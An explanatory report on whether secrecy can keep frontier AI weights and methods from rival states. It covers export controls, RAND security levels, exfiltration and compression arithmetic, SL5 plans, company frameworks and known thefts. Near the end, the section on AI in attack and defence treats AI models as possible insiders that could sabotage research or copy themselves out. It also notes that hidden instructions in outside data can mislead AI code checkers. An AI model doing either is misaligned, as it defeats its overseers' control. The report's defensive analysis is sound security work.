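# Can secrecy keep frontier AI models from rival states?

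## What would a rival state need to obtain, and what is the dispute about?

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies build such models, most of them in the United States, with Chinese firms some months behind. Governments expect the models to matter for cyber operations, weapons research, intelligence work and economic growth. For several years, investors, officials and company heads have therefore argued over whether developers should keep them secret so that rival states, above all China, cannot obtain them. Opponents of secrecy say that a determined state will get the models anyway, and that secrecy then keeps them only from the public, smaller firms and allies.

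The argument began to shape government policy in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the order unprecedented. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The department lifted the controls at the end of June. In October China's Ministry of Commerce also published a draft that could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" Chinese language models, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

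### How a frontier model comes to exist

To train a model, a developer needs data, compute (the processing power used to train or run models) and algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build or run.

A frontier AI model begins as a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. The developer feeds the network text and computer code, cut into short pieces called tokens, and has it predict each next token. A program measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After trillions of tokens, the network continues text very well.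 Next, the developer trains it on example conversations and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and rewards the outputs that people or programs rate highly.

A finished model is much cheaper to run than to make, which makes theft attractive because whoever obtains the weights pays only to run it. By a common rule of thumb, the first phase of training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers, takes only about two operations per weight for each token. The arithmetic used for training would therefore be enough to write some 45 trillion tokens of answers.

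### What each prize would give a rival

A model's weights are stored as a file that can fit on a portable drive. The large Llama model's weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A state with such a file and enough chips for inference can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train away its refusals and adapt it to its own purposes. The file does not contain the training data, the code or the reasons for the developer's choices. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) compares the weights to the tip of an iceberg. So the thief gets only the model as it was when the file was copied, and it loses value as better models appear.

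Methods would take a rival longer to use than a finished model. A rival that learns how a developer mixes its data, keeps a run stable across thousands of chips or chooses which tasks to reward must still find the data and the chips and carry out the training. But the know-how is also useful for the next model, and an engineer who changes jobs can carry it in memory without taking any files. Its value depends on what the rival lacks. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. On those figures, China is shorter of chips than of people who could use the methods.

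A rival may also settle for access to the model's answers, which it can use directly or train on. In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model on the replies, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes distillation as now common in Chinese industry. It adds that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce all of the teacher's abilities or remove the need for compute.

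Guarding the weights does not close this last route, because the companies earn their money by selling answers. They can refuse some customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their flagship models in mainland China (Fortune, 2026). They can also hold back part of the output. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, suggested that its reasoning model would not explain how it reached a conclusion because the explanation might give hints about the technology (Albergotti, 2024, *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*). The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 went further than either measure by treating access to a model as an export in itself.

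### Closed models, open weights and transparency

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's servers, if at all. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and change them. The press often calls such models "open source", though a developer can publish the weights and keep its data and training code private.

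Some companies release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Meta keeps its larger model, Muse Spark, closed, but distilled it to train the Glimmer series that it released in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, withheld the weights of the latest version of its flagship model, according to Ding and Anderson.

Secrecy, in this dispute, means keeping weights and training methods from outsiders. Transparency is a separate choice, though people often conflate the two. A developer can publish a model's capabilities, test results and incidents without releasing its weights, or release the weights and say almost nothing about its tests. The two choices do overlap somewhat, because a rival can learn from a published result that something is possible, and may learn how to do it from a detailed account of a test.

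One example is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July 2026 signed by 235 companies, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories object that closed models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Published tests or outside inspection would address at least part of this lack of information without releasing the weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated the questions separately in a statement that Anthropic published the same month. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

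### The case for secrecy

The best-known version of the case came from Khosla, a venture capitalist who had co-founded Sun Microsystems. In early March 2024, just after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, in part because it had stopped making its work open source, Khosla defended the company on X. His firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied on 2 March, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He added that AI was the more serious matter for national security, and that the United States was in a technological and economic war with China that it had to win. Confino (2024) recorded the exchange in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*.

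The reasoning behind the comparison is that the most capable models give a state military and economic power, and the United States leads in building them. Once a model is released, every other state can get it immediately and for free, and nobody can recall it. On this reasoning, the leading country should keep its best models to itself.

The argument gained force in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded by calling for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing weights at all.

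Khosla's own objection was narrower. He told Albergotti in October 2024 that he opposed only the release of state-of-the-art models. He thought American firms could probably build data centres in the Gulf states, as long as they did not send technology there that was still in development. He was stricter about methods. In *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024), he said he would prefer the Chinese to publish their research and the Americans not to. The interviewer had asked him about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had urged the government and the leading companies to treat the technology as a military secret in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

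### The reply

Andreessen responded on 3 March by granting the comparison for the sake of argument. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, the laboratories needed security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. Instead, they had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and a spy would only have to bribe the cleaners to plug a USB stick into a laptop. He assumed, Confino reports, that China already received nightly downloads of all American AI research and code, and concluded from this that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once.

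Andreessen's call to nationalise was a *reductio*. He was suggesting that anyone who takes the Manhattan Project seriously as a model should also accept its guards and government ownership, which hardly anyone in Silicon Valley would. In a follow-up post he called every part of the scenario absurd. He said that AI was mathematics and not a nuclear weapon, that companies of any size should be free to pursue it, and that the state should not take them over. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, likewise reports his clarification that he did not want the government to intervene.

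It is less clear how much of the factual claim he meant. He seems to have stood by the claim that security is weak, because in a talk the same month, a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), he repeated that outsiders can very easily penetrate software companies, again citing the cleaners and the USB stick. But he presented the nightly downloads as an assumption and gave no evidence for them. Musk, who joined in, said that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property, not that one had done so.

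Khosla agreed that the leading laboratories needed better protection, and wanted the government to provide and require it. All three men therefore thought security was poor, but Khosla concluded that the companies should fix it, while Andreessen concluded that the secrecy was a pretence. Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz has since taken the same view of know-how. The summary of his talk in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) dismisses keeping secrets as a delusion, on the grounds that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals.

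Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, put the reply most plainly in a letter published on 23 July 2024 with the release of Llama 3.1, which Meta also had commercial reasons to release. Some people wanted to close models to keep them from China, but he wrote that "this will not work" because America's adversaries were very good at espionage and a model that fits on a thumb drive was relatively easy to steal. Andreessen had spoken of stolen methods, in the form of research and code, whereas Zuckerberg was talking about stolen weights. Zuckerberg added that closing models would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead* summarised him as saying that it would leave the leading models with a handful of large companies and America's adversaries.

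### The premises of the reply

Four premises carry the argument. Its advocates rarely set them out separately.

1. A capable state can steal the weights of a closed model.
2. Where it cannot steal them, it can copy the model through its answers or build an equivalent by its own work.
3. Secrecy therefore shuts out only those who can do neither, namely the public, small firms and allied countries.
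4. The public can trust neither a company that holds a secret model nor a foreign government that obtains one to act in the public's interest.

Secrecy fails if a rival state can either steal a frontier model or develop one independently. Whether theft would work depends on how strong the defences are, and RAND, an American research institute, has drawn up a scale of five security levels for them. Copying and building could work even if no one ever stole a file. Amodei makes the related point in Anthropic's statement that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security service.

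The third premise doesn't follow from the first two alone. It also assumes that the rival gets the model soon enough and cheaply enough that secrecy gains nothing, and that the others are shut out. Most of the others can still pay to use a closed model through its developer's servers. That access depends on permission, which a government can withdraw within a day, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026.

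A company could abuse even a perfectly guarded model, so trust is a separate issue from security. IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other* finds that the case for secrecy rests on an unstated assumption that only certain people and companies are fit to handle the technology. But someone who distrusts both the company and the foreign government has a reason to want the model in more hands and a reason to keep it from that government.

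Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that developers should publish their weights. If China has stolen a model, publishing it would also give it to every other government and to every criminal group with the hardware to run it, and the developer could never take it back. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them. It argues for release on other grounds, namely that it makes access cheaper, increases competition, keeps customers from being tied to one supplier, and gives defenders tools as good as the attackers'. These would be reasons for release even if secrecy worked perfectly, and they need to be defended separately.

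Many of the people involved hold mixed positions. Khosla would not restrict older models. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models, but his company sells closed ones and he asks for limits on chip sales and large-scale distillation. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalizing the illicit extraction of American models' capabilities and supporting an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models that would also be open-weight.

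### Denial, delay and cost

Whether secrecy works depends on its purpose. It might permanently deny the rival the capability, or delay it by months or years. Or it might only force the rival to use more money, chips and skilled people, and to risk having more of its spies exposed.

The Manhattan Project comparison and Zuckerberg's answer that closing models will not keep them from China both suggest that the aim is to deny rivals the models entirely, but much of the policy argument is about delaying them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts, as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Andreessen's nightly downloads, if they were real, would mean that secrecy delays a rival by one day and adds almost nothing to its costs.

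A rival can take whichever route is open, and this limits what any one safeguard can gain. Write *t*ₛ, *t*꜀ and *t*ᵦ for the time that a rival needs to steal a model, to copy it through its answers, and to build an equivalent. The capability lag is then roughly the smallest of the three:

lag ≈ min(*t*ₛ, *t*꜀, *t*ᵦ)

If China could build an equivalent model in eight months (an illustrative figure), perfect protection of the weights would gain at most eight months. If theft took two weeks, the lag would be two weeks, however slow the other routes were. The rival's cost similarly depends on the cheapest route, which may not be the fastest. A rival may also combine routes, for instance by using distillation to shorten its own development. Keeping a rival from ever obtaining an equivalent would require all three routes to stay closed permanently.

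The value of a delay depends on how the leader uses it. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive security work. Even a few months' delay is useful if the defenders repair their software in that time, but much less useful otherwise.

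## Can model weights be protected from a capable intelligence service?

How quickly a rival could steal a model depends on the rival's effort and the defences in place. The usual standard for measuring both comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The others included government security specialists and experts on insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, the team listed 38 kinds of attack, estimated how likely attackers of different strength were to succeed with each, and proposed defences to match.

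### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system would probably withstand attacks of that class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level | Main additions at that level |
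|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, encryption in transit, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee who already has access | SL3 | Few copies, restricted interfaces for staff, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
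| OC4: standard operations of leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state infrastructure | SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100, four independent layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, techniques years ahead of public knowledge | SL5 | Isolated network, purpose-built hardware, armed guards, eight independent layers |

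The same country can appear in both the OC4 and OC5 rows. RAND estimates that the leading states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a company needs SL5 to keep out China therefore depends on whether China would use one of its few OC5 operations on that company's model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) at first reported Nevo as saying that any "Manhattan Project for AI" would need SL5. The magazine later corrected this to say that a project would need SL5 only if it was so strategically important that it had to withstand top-priority state operations.

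Even SL5 does not guarantee permanent protection. RAND's definition requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations. If it stopped four out of five, a rival that made five independent attempts would have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once. But operations on this scale take years, and a rival may not have time for five attempts while the model is still worth having.

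### How likely an attack is to work

RAND's 38 kinds of attack fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, signal interception or entry to isolated networks, physical intrusion, tampering through suppliers, and human agents.

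RAND scored each attack from 1 to 5 by how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with it against an average technology company with SL1 protection. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent.

Bribery and similar cooperation score 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Andreessen's story of the bribed cleaner is therefore realistic for a poorly protected company, and a crime syndicate (OC3) could bribe a cleaner about as well as an ordinary state operation (OC4) could. Getting an agent hired scores only 1 for OC3, but 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. It is one of eight attacks, out of 38, that RAND thinks only state operations are likely to manage.

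RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so these scores are not the chances of stealing a model. A theft may need several successes in a row, and defences are built in layers because each added step lowers the thief's overall chance. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, and the thief cannot try again, all three will succeed only about 34 percent of the time.

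The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary digital break-ins, but much less about OC4 and OC5, or about physical, supply-chain and human attacks. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers that matter most here. RAND suspects the scores may be too low, partly because many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, since the cases are secret. RAND's other reason, that states use the same tools in many operations, is easier to accept. Reusing tools makes one more theft far less expensive than the price of developing them would suggest.

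### What the levels require

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good commercial practice, and there was little dispute about them. At SL2 a company keeps the weights on a limited number of monitored servers, hires outsiders to test its defences and has qualified staff on call at all hours. But SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

SL3 mainly guards against insiders. Even authorised employees can no longer simply open the weights file and copy it. They submit their work to software that runs the model and returns only the results, or they work in a room with no network connection and carry no storage devices in or out. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own programs on the weights with capped output, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network,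 and 20 to make copies.

At SL4, the company stops relying on software at the most critical points and limits outgoing data physically, for instance with low-bandwidth cables. It also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside an area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Staff leave phones and laptops outside. The company vets its investors, and the security team can overrule product managers. RAND suspects that no standard cloud service could meet these requirements.

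SL5 requires training and much of the research to take place on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month. Nobody may work with the system alone, and if the company loses an encryption key, it loses the data too. To serve customers at this level, RAND proposes a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without ever releasing it. The device would hold the weights and return only answers, but RAND knew of no existing version.

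RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It expected some of the work to take years, without saying how many, and thought companies would probably need help from the national security agencies. Its experts were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, but others called so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

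### Why the size of a model helps the defender

Weights are an unusual kind of secret because they are very large, can be kept in a small number of places, and hardly ever need to be read in full by a person. Chips read them constantly to produce answers, but only the answers have to leave the building, at a few bytes per word. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights. Methods are harder to contain because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, some can leak in a brief conversation.

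Size is little protection against a thief who can plug a drive into the right machine. The 810-gigabyte file of the largest Llama 3.1 model does fit on a portable drive, much as Zuckerberg said. Over a network, size matters a great deal. The time that a transfer takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the channel:

*T* = *M* / *r*

Sending a 2-terabyte model through a channel capped at 0.1 megabytes per second would take about 231 days. At 10 megabytes per second, it would take about 2.3 days. Compression shortens these times. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model sixteenfold with little loss of ability. The same ratio would cut the 231 days to about two weeks.

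A cap is useful if it makes theft slower than the rival's other routes. If China could build an equivalent model in eight months, as in the earlier illustration, a thief who needs 231 days to move the file gains almost nothing. RAND suggests a much tighter limit at SL4, with no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size leaving a protected installation in a year, so the full file would take 20 years to move. Because compressed or partial copies may still be useful, RAND advises companies to plan as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. A file one-tenth the size would still take two years to move.

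### What helps the attacker

But companies make their money by sending data out. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. Ten million such users would receive about 300 gigabytes a day, so each week the company would send out about as much data as a 2-terabyte model contains. A thief who could misuse even part of that traffic would not need years to steal the model.

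Under RAND's 5 percent limit, each protected installation running such a model could send out 100 gigabytes a year, enough for about 9,000 of these users. To serve ten million, the company would need about 1,100 installations, each with its own copy of the weights. It could treat each server or small group of servers as a separate installation, but then the weights would no longer be stored in only a few places.

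This arithmetic may explain why output caps caused what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts. Some considered caps an extremely useful safeguard that would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use and not work anyway. The first group is probably right about a model that only a company's own staff use. The objections are much stronger for a popular public service, especially one that also produces images, sound or video.

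A model offered to the public also has to be online. Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. He contrasted this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a device can use a key 100 million times without giving it away.

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were also a significant source of risk, whether they acted from resentment, for money or under threat. Restricting access to the weights helps, but many of researchers' tools for debugging and studying models require the full weights. To reach SL3, a company therefore has to replace some of its ordinary working methods as well as screen its staff.

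States can also use zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed. RAND expects capable states to hold several at any time, so it recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. The number of layers rises from two at SL3 to eight at SL5 because a state with many zero-days may defeat several layers in one operation.

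### Is SL5 attainable?

There is good evidence that model weights cannot be protected from a capable intelligence service today. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. He adds that the United States would still be years away from such protection even if its security depended on it tomorrow. RAND's list of past victims includes American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, so money and expertise have not been enough.

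Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, is more hopeful. In her conference talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she called SL5 "really, really hard" and thought most frontier companies were then only somewhere between SL2 and SL3. But she believed the United States could still reach SL5 if government and industry worked together, and that trying would at least make attacks much more expensive.

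The two views are compatible, because one is about existing systems and the other is about systems nobody has built yet. The real disagreement is between Thiergart and the RAND experts who think nothing will ever impede an OC5 operation. Much depends on whether engineers can learn to protect weights the way they already protect cryptographic keys. The success of hardware security modules suggests that a secret can be in constant use and still never leave the device. But a key is used in one small, fixed calculation, whereas a frontier model runs across many chips that have to exchange data quickly, and its developer wants to keep changing it. RAND left open how to stop the weights from leaking through training updates and the model's answers.

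*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan so far. The Task Force produced this preliminary draft with government specialists and security staff from AI companies. It is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft adapts ten families of security controls from a catalogue by the US standards institute NIST, and focuses on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

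Under the draft, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and approved code may run. A hardware limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from removing the weights even if every other defence failed unnoticed. Anything too large for the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

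The network in the draft has no part that the public can reach, so a company could not sell access to a model protected this way. The loss is smaller than it seems, because the Task Force mainly has in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which might earn more by using its best model than by renting it out. But if SL5 is attainable only for models that the public cannot reach, the strongest form of secrecy also excludes every customer. Zuckerberg and others who object that secrecy excludes the public would have a better case against SL5 than against today's closed models, which anyone in a permitted country can pay to use.

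The draft also leaves some large problems unsolved. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be thorough enough without government help, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state. They also say that current commercial AI chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and chipmakers do not design their protections to withstand physical attack. Chipmakers need years to develop stronger protections, so AI companies would have to ask for them long before they need them.

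Nevo's essay, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, proposes a national effort over two to three years. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small prototypes that run models but do not train them, and finally build full-scale sites at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Hackers from American intelligence and the military would test important AI systems by attacking them four times a year.

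The argument for public money is that companies gain too little from the last layers of security to pay for them themselves. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), each extra layer costs much more than the one before, while most of the national security benefit goes to the rest of society. IFP adds that a company may fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not. These points suggest that companies won't build SL5 on their own even if it would work, but they don't show that it would.

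### The cost to research speed

High security slows research, though nobody seems to know by how much. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of what the stricter measures would cost, and the most controversial measures were the ones they expected to harm productivity and collaboration most.

Limiting how much data can leave a data centre also makes training harder. Developers increasingly want to spread a training run across several data centres, which must then share their updates to the model. A full update contains one number for every weight, so without compression it can be about as large as the model itself. A limit low enough to keep the weights in will therefore also block the updates. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between buildings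 once a day on physical media.

Protecting model weights also depends on the people who work with them. Government background checks can take months or years, and many leading AI researchers come from China, which makes their past harder for American investigators to check. Thiergart thought that American clearance procedures were too slow for the industry. She also warned that AI companies would lose too much productivity if they followed the usual practice in secret programmes, where each group knows only its own part of the work. Few engineers want to move to a remote site. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota.

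Nevo replied that SL5 would impose its strictest rules only on the small groups that work directly with the weights of frontier models. The draft standard similarly lets researchers try out new code quickly on the wider isolated network, outside the enclaves. Nevo also argued that preparing for SL5 does not in itself slow anyone down, because a company can develop the tools and leave them unused until it needs them. This is true of research into better chips and faster vetting, but less true of a company that has already spread its training over several cities and then has to bring it back into one building.

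Security that slows the leader's own research can defeat its purpose, which is to keep the leader ahead. Suppose security delays a rival's theft of a model by four months but delays the leader's next model by three. The leader would gain only about a month on that rival, and may lose ground to a competitor that accepted more risk.

### What AI does to attack and defence

AI systems can now do some of the work of both attacking and defending computer systems. In May 2025, Thiergart pointed to a recent case in which someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, which many people had thought AI models could not yet do. Defenders can repair such a flaw if they find it before attackers exploit it.

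Nevo expects attackers to benefit from AI sooner than defenders. Attackers can try a new tool immediately on existing weaknesses, while defenders usually have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems. He also expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, a crime syndicate with an OC3 budget might soon be able to do what required an OC4 operation in 2024. RAND's scores describe only what was feasible when it collected them, and RAND warned that some could change substantially.

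But unlike most defenders, an AI company can use its newest model to search its own code for flaws before any outsider has the model. Anthropic gave other defenders a similar head start with Mythos Preview. The head start helps less with software and chips that a company buys from others, because it may find flaws there that only the supplier can repair. The leading laboratories can also have billions of lines of their own code to search, according to IFP.

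Better hacking makes less difference against physical limits. A cable limited to 0.1 megabytes per second carries no more data when the attacker has better software, though better compression would shrink the stolen file. AI is therefore likely to make software defences less dependable and to increase the value of the hardware limits, isolated rooms and guards that SL4 and SL5 rely on. These measures also cost the most and take the longest to put in place.

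Using AI for defence creates risks of its own. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models as a new kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the building. They expect most defences against spies to work against such a model too, but their first draft contains none designed specifically for it. An attacker could also hide instructions in outside data or code to mislead an AI system that checks software for flaws. The best available methods of detecting them do not work reliably against sophisticated attackers, so Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area and having people examine what the automated checks flag.

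## How well are AI companies protected, and what has been stolen so far?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the precautions it takes when it finds them, including protecting the weights. In the 2025 versions, none of the five companies promised to keep its weights safe from a capable state targeting it specifically. Companies revise these frameworks often, so their promises may have changed since.

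### What the companies promise

Anthropic was the most specific. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a security standard called ASL-3, designed to stop criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use known techniques against many targets at once. The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic in particular, and shortly before the release the company also excluded sophisticated insiders. Apart from those insiders, this is roughly protection against what RAND calls OC3 attackers.

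xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, and made no such claim about states. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. But these were recommendations for the whole industry, and the framework did not say which level Google itself had reached. For models in its most dangerous category, Meta promised protection against theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI listed good practices, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, without committing itself to stop any particular class of attacker.

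The frameworks promise so little about states partly because they serve a different purpose. Anthropic excluded the strongest states, arguing that its model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning makes sense if the worry is an amateur using the model to build a biological weapon. But it doesn't help preserve the American lead, because China could gain a great deal, commercially and scientifically, from a model that added nothing to its arsenal.

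Outsiders also can't easily check these promises. OpenAI's framework calls for third-party audits and Anthropic's standard calls for independent validation, but the companies hire the auditors and decide how much to publish. Thiergart's outside estimate of SL2 to SL3 for most of the companies fits their own accounts. So there is little dispute that a capable state could steal a frontier model, but it is less clear whether one already has.

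### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the strongest public claim that China has already broken in. It says that all American frontier laboratories "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers and researchers at the leading companies. Most of the people they quote are anonymous, and the published text has many redactions.

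"Penetrated" could mean that China has an informant on the staff, has copied the company's methods, or holds the weights. The wording closely follows that of one former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence, who told the brothers that all the laboratories were almost certainly "severely penetrated". They do not say what he based this on.

Harris and Harris advise readers to assume that the Chinese government knows all the algorithmic secrets of every American lab and has passed them to its leading AI firms. They argue that these secrets are clearly easy to steal. Researchers told them that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. But Harris and Harris admit in a footnote that they have no specific information about which Chinese firms received anything. Their closest example of an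 actual theft comes from a former senior intelligence official, who said that China acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to its university students.

The evidence on weights is thinner. Insiders told the brothers during an earlier investigation, between 2022 and early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The report names no model, date or thief. It describes two security flaws in more detail, based on a former OpenAI researcher's account. One gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. The researcher said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. The brothers reason that if they had heard of these flaws, China probably had too. That would show that China had an opportunity to steal the weights, but not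 that it did so.

The report also lists public cases, which are easier to check. In one, a Chinese hacking group tried to send infected emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI reported this in October 2024 and said its defences had kept the emails out of company inboxes. The others include the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key and of trade secrets from Google, but neither thief took a frontier model.

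Harris and Harris want the government to secure frontier AI research, and possibly to run it as a national project, so an alarming account of present security helps their case, but they may still be right. Their most convincing evidence is firsthand. As independent researchers with no official access, they were hearing about unreleased training runs as early as 2020. If two outsiders could learn this much from gossip, a foreign intelligence service could surely learn more. China has therefore probably had informants in at least some of the companies, and some methods have probably leaked. The report gives much less reason to believe that China has the model weights.

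### The engineer who copied Google's files

One employee, Linwei Ding, committed the best-documented theft from a frontier developer. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer on the data centres where the company trains its models. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised the number to more than 1,000 in the February 2025 indictment, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. At the trial they presented more than 2,000 pages.

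San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists the categories of stolen information that prosecutors described: the designs of Google's own AI chips and of systems built from graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. This is know-how for building the machines that train and run models, not model weights. For a country short of advanced chips, it might be more useful in the long run than any single model.

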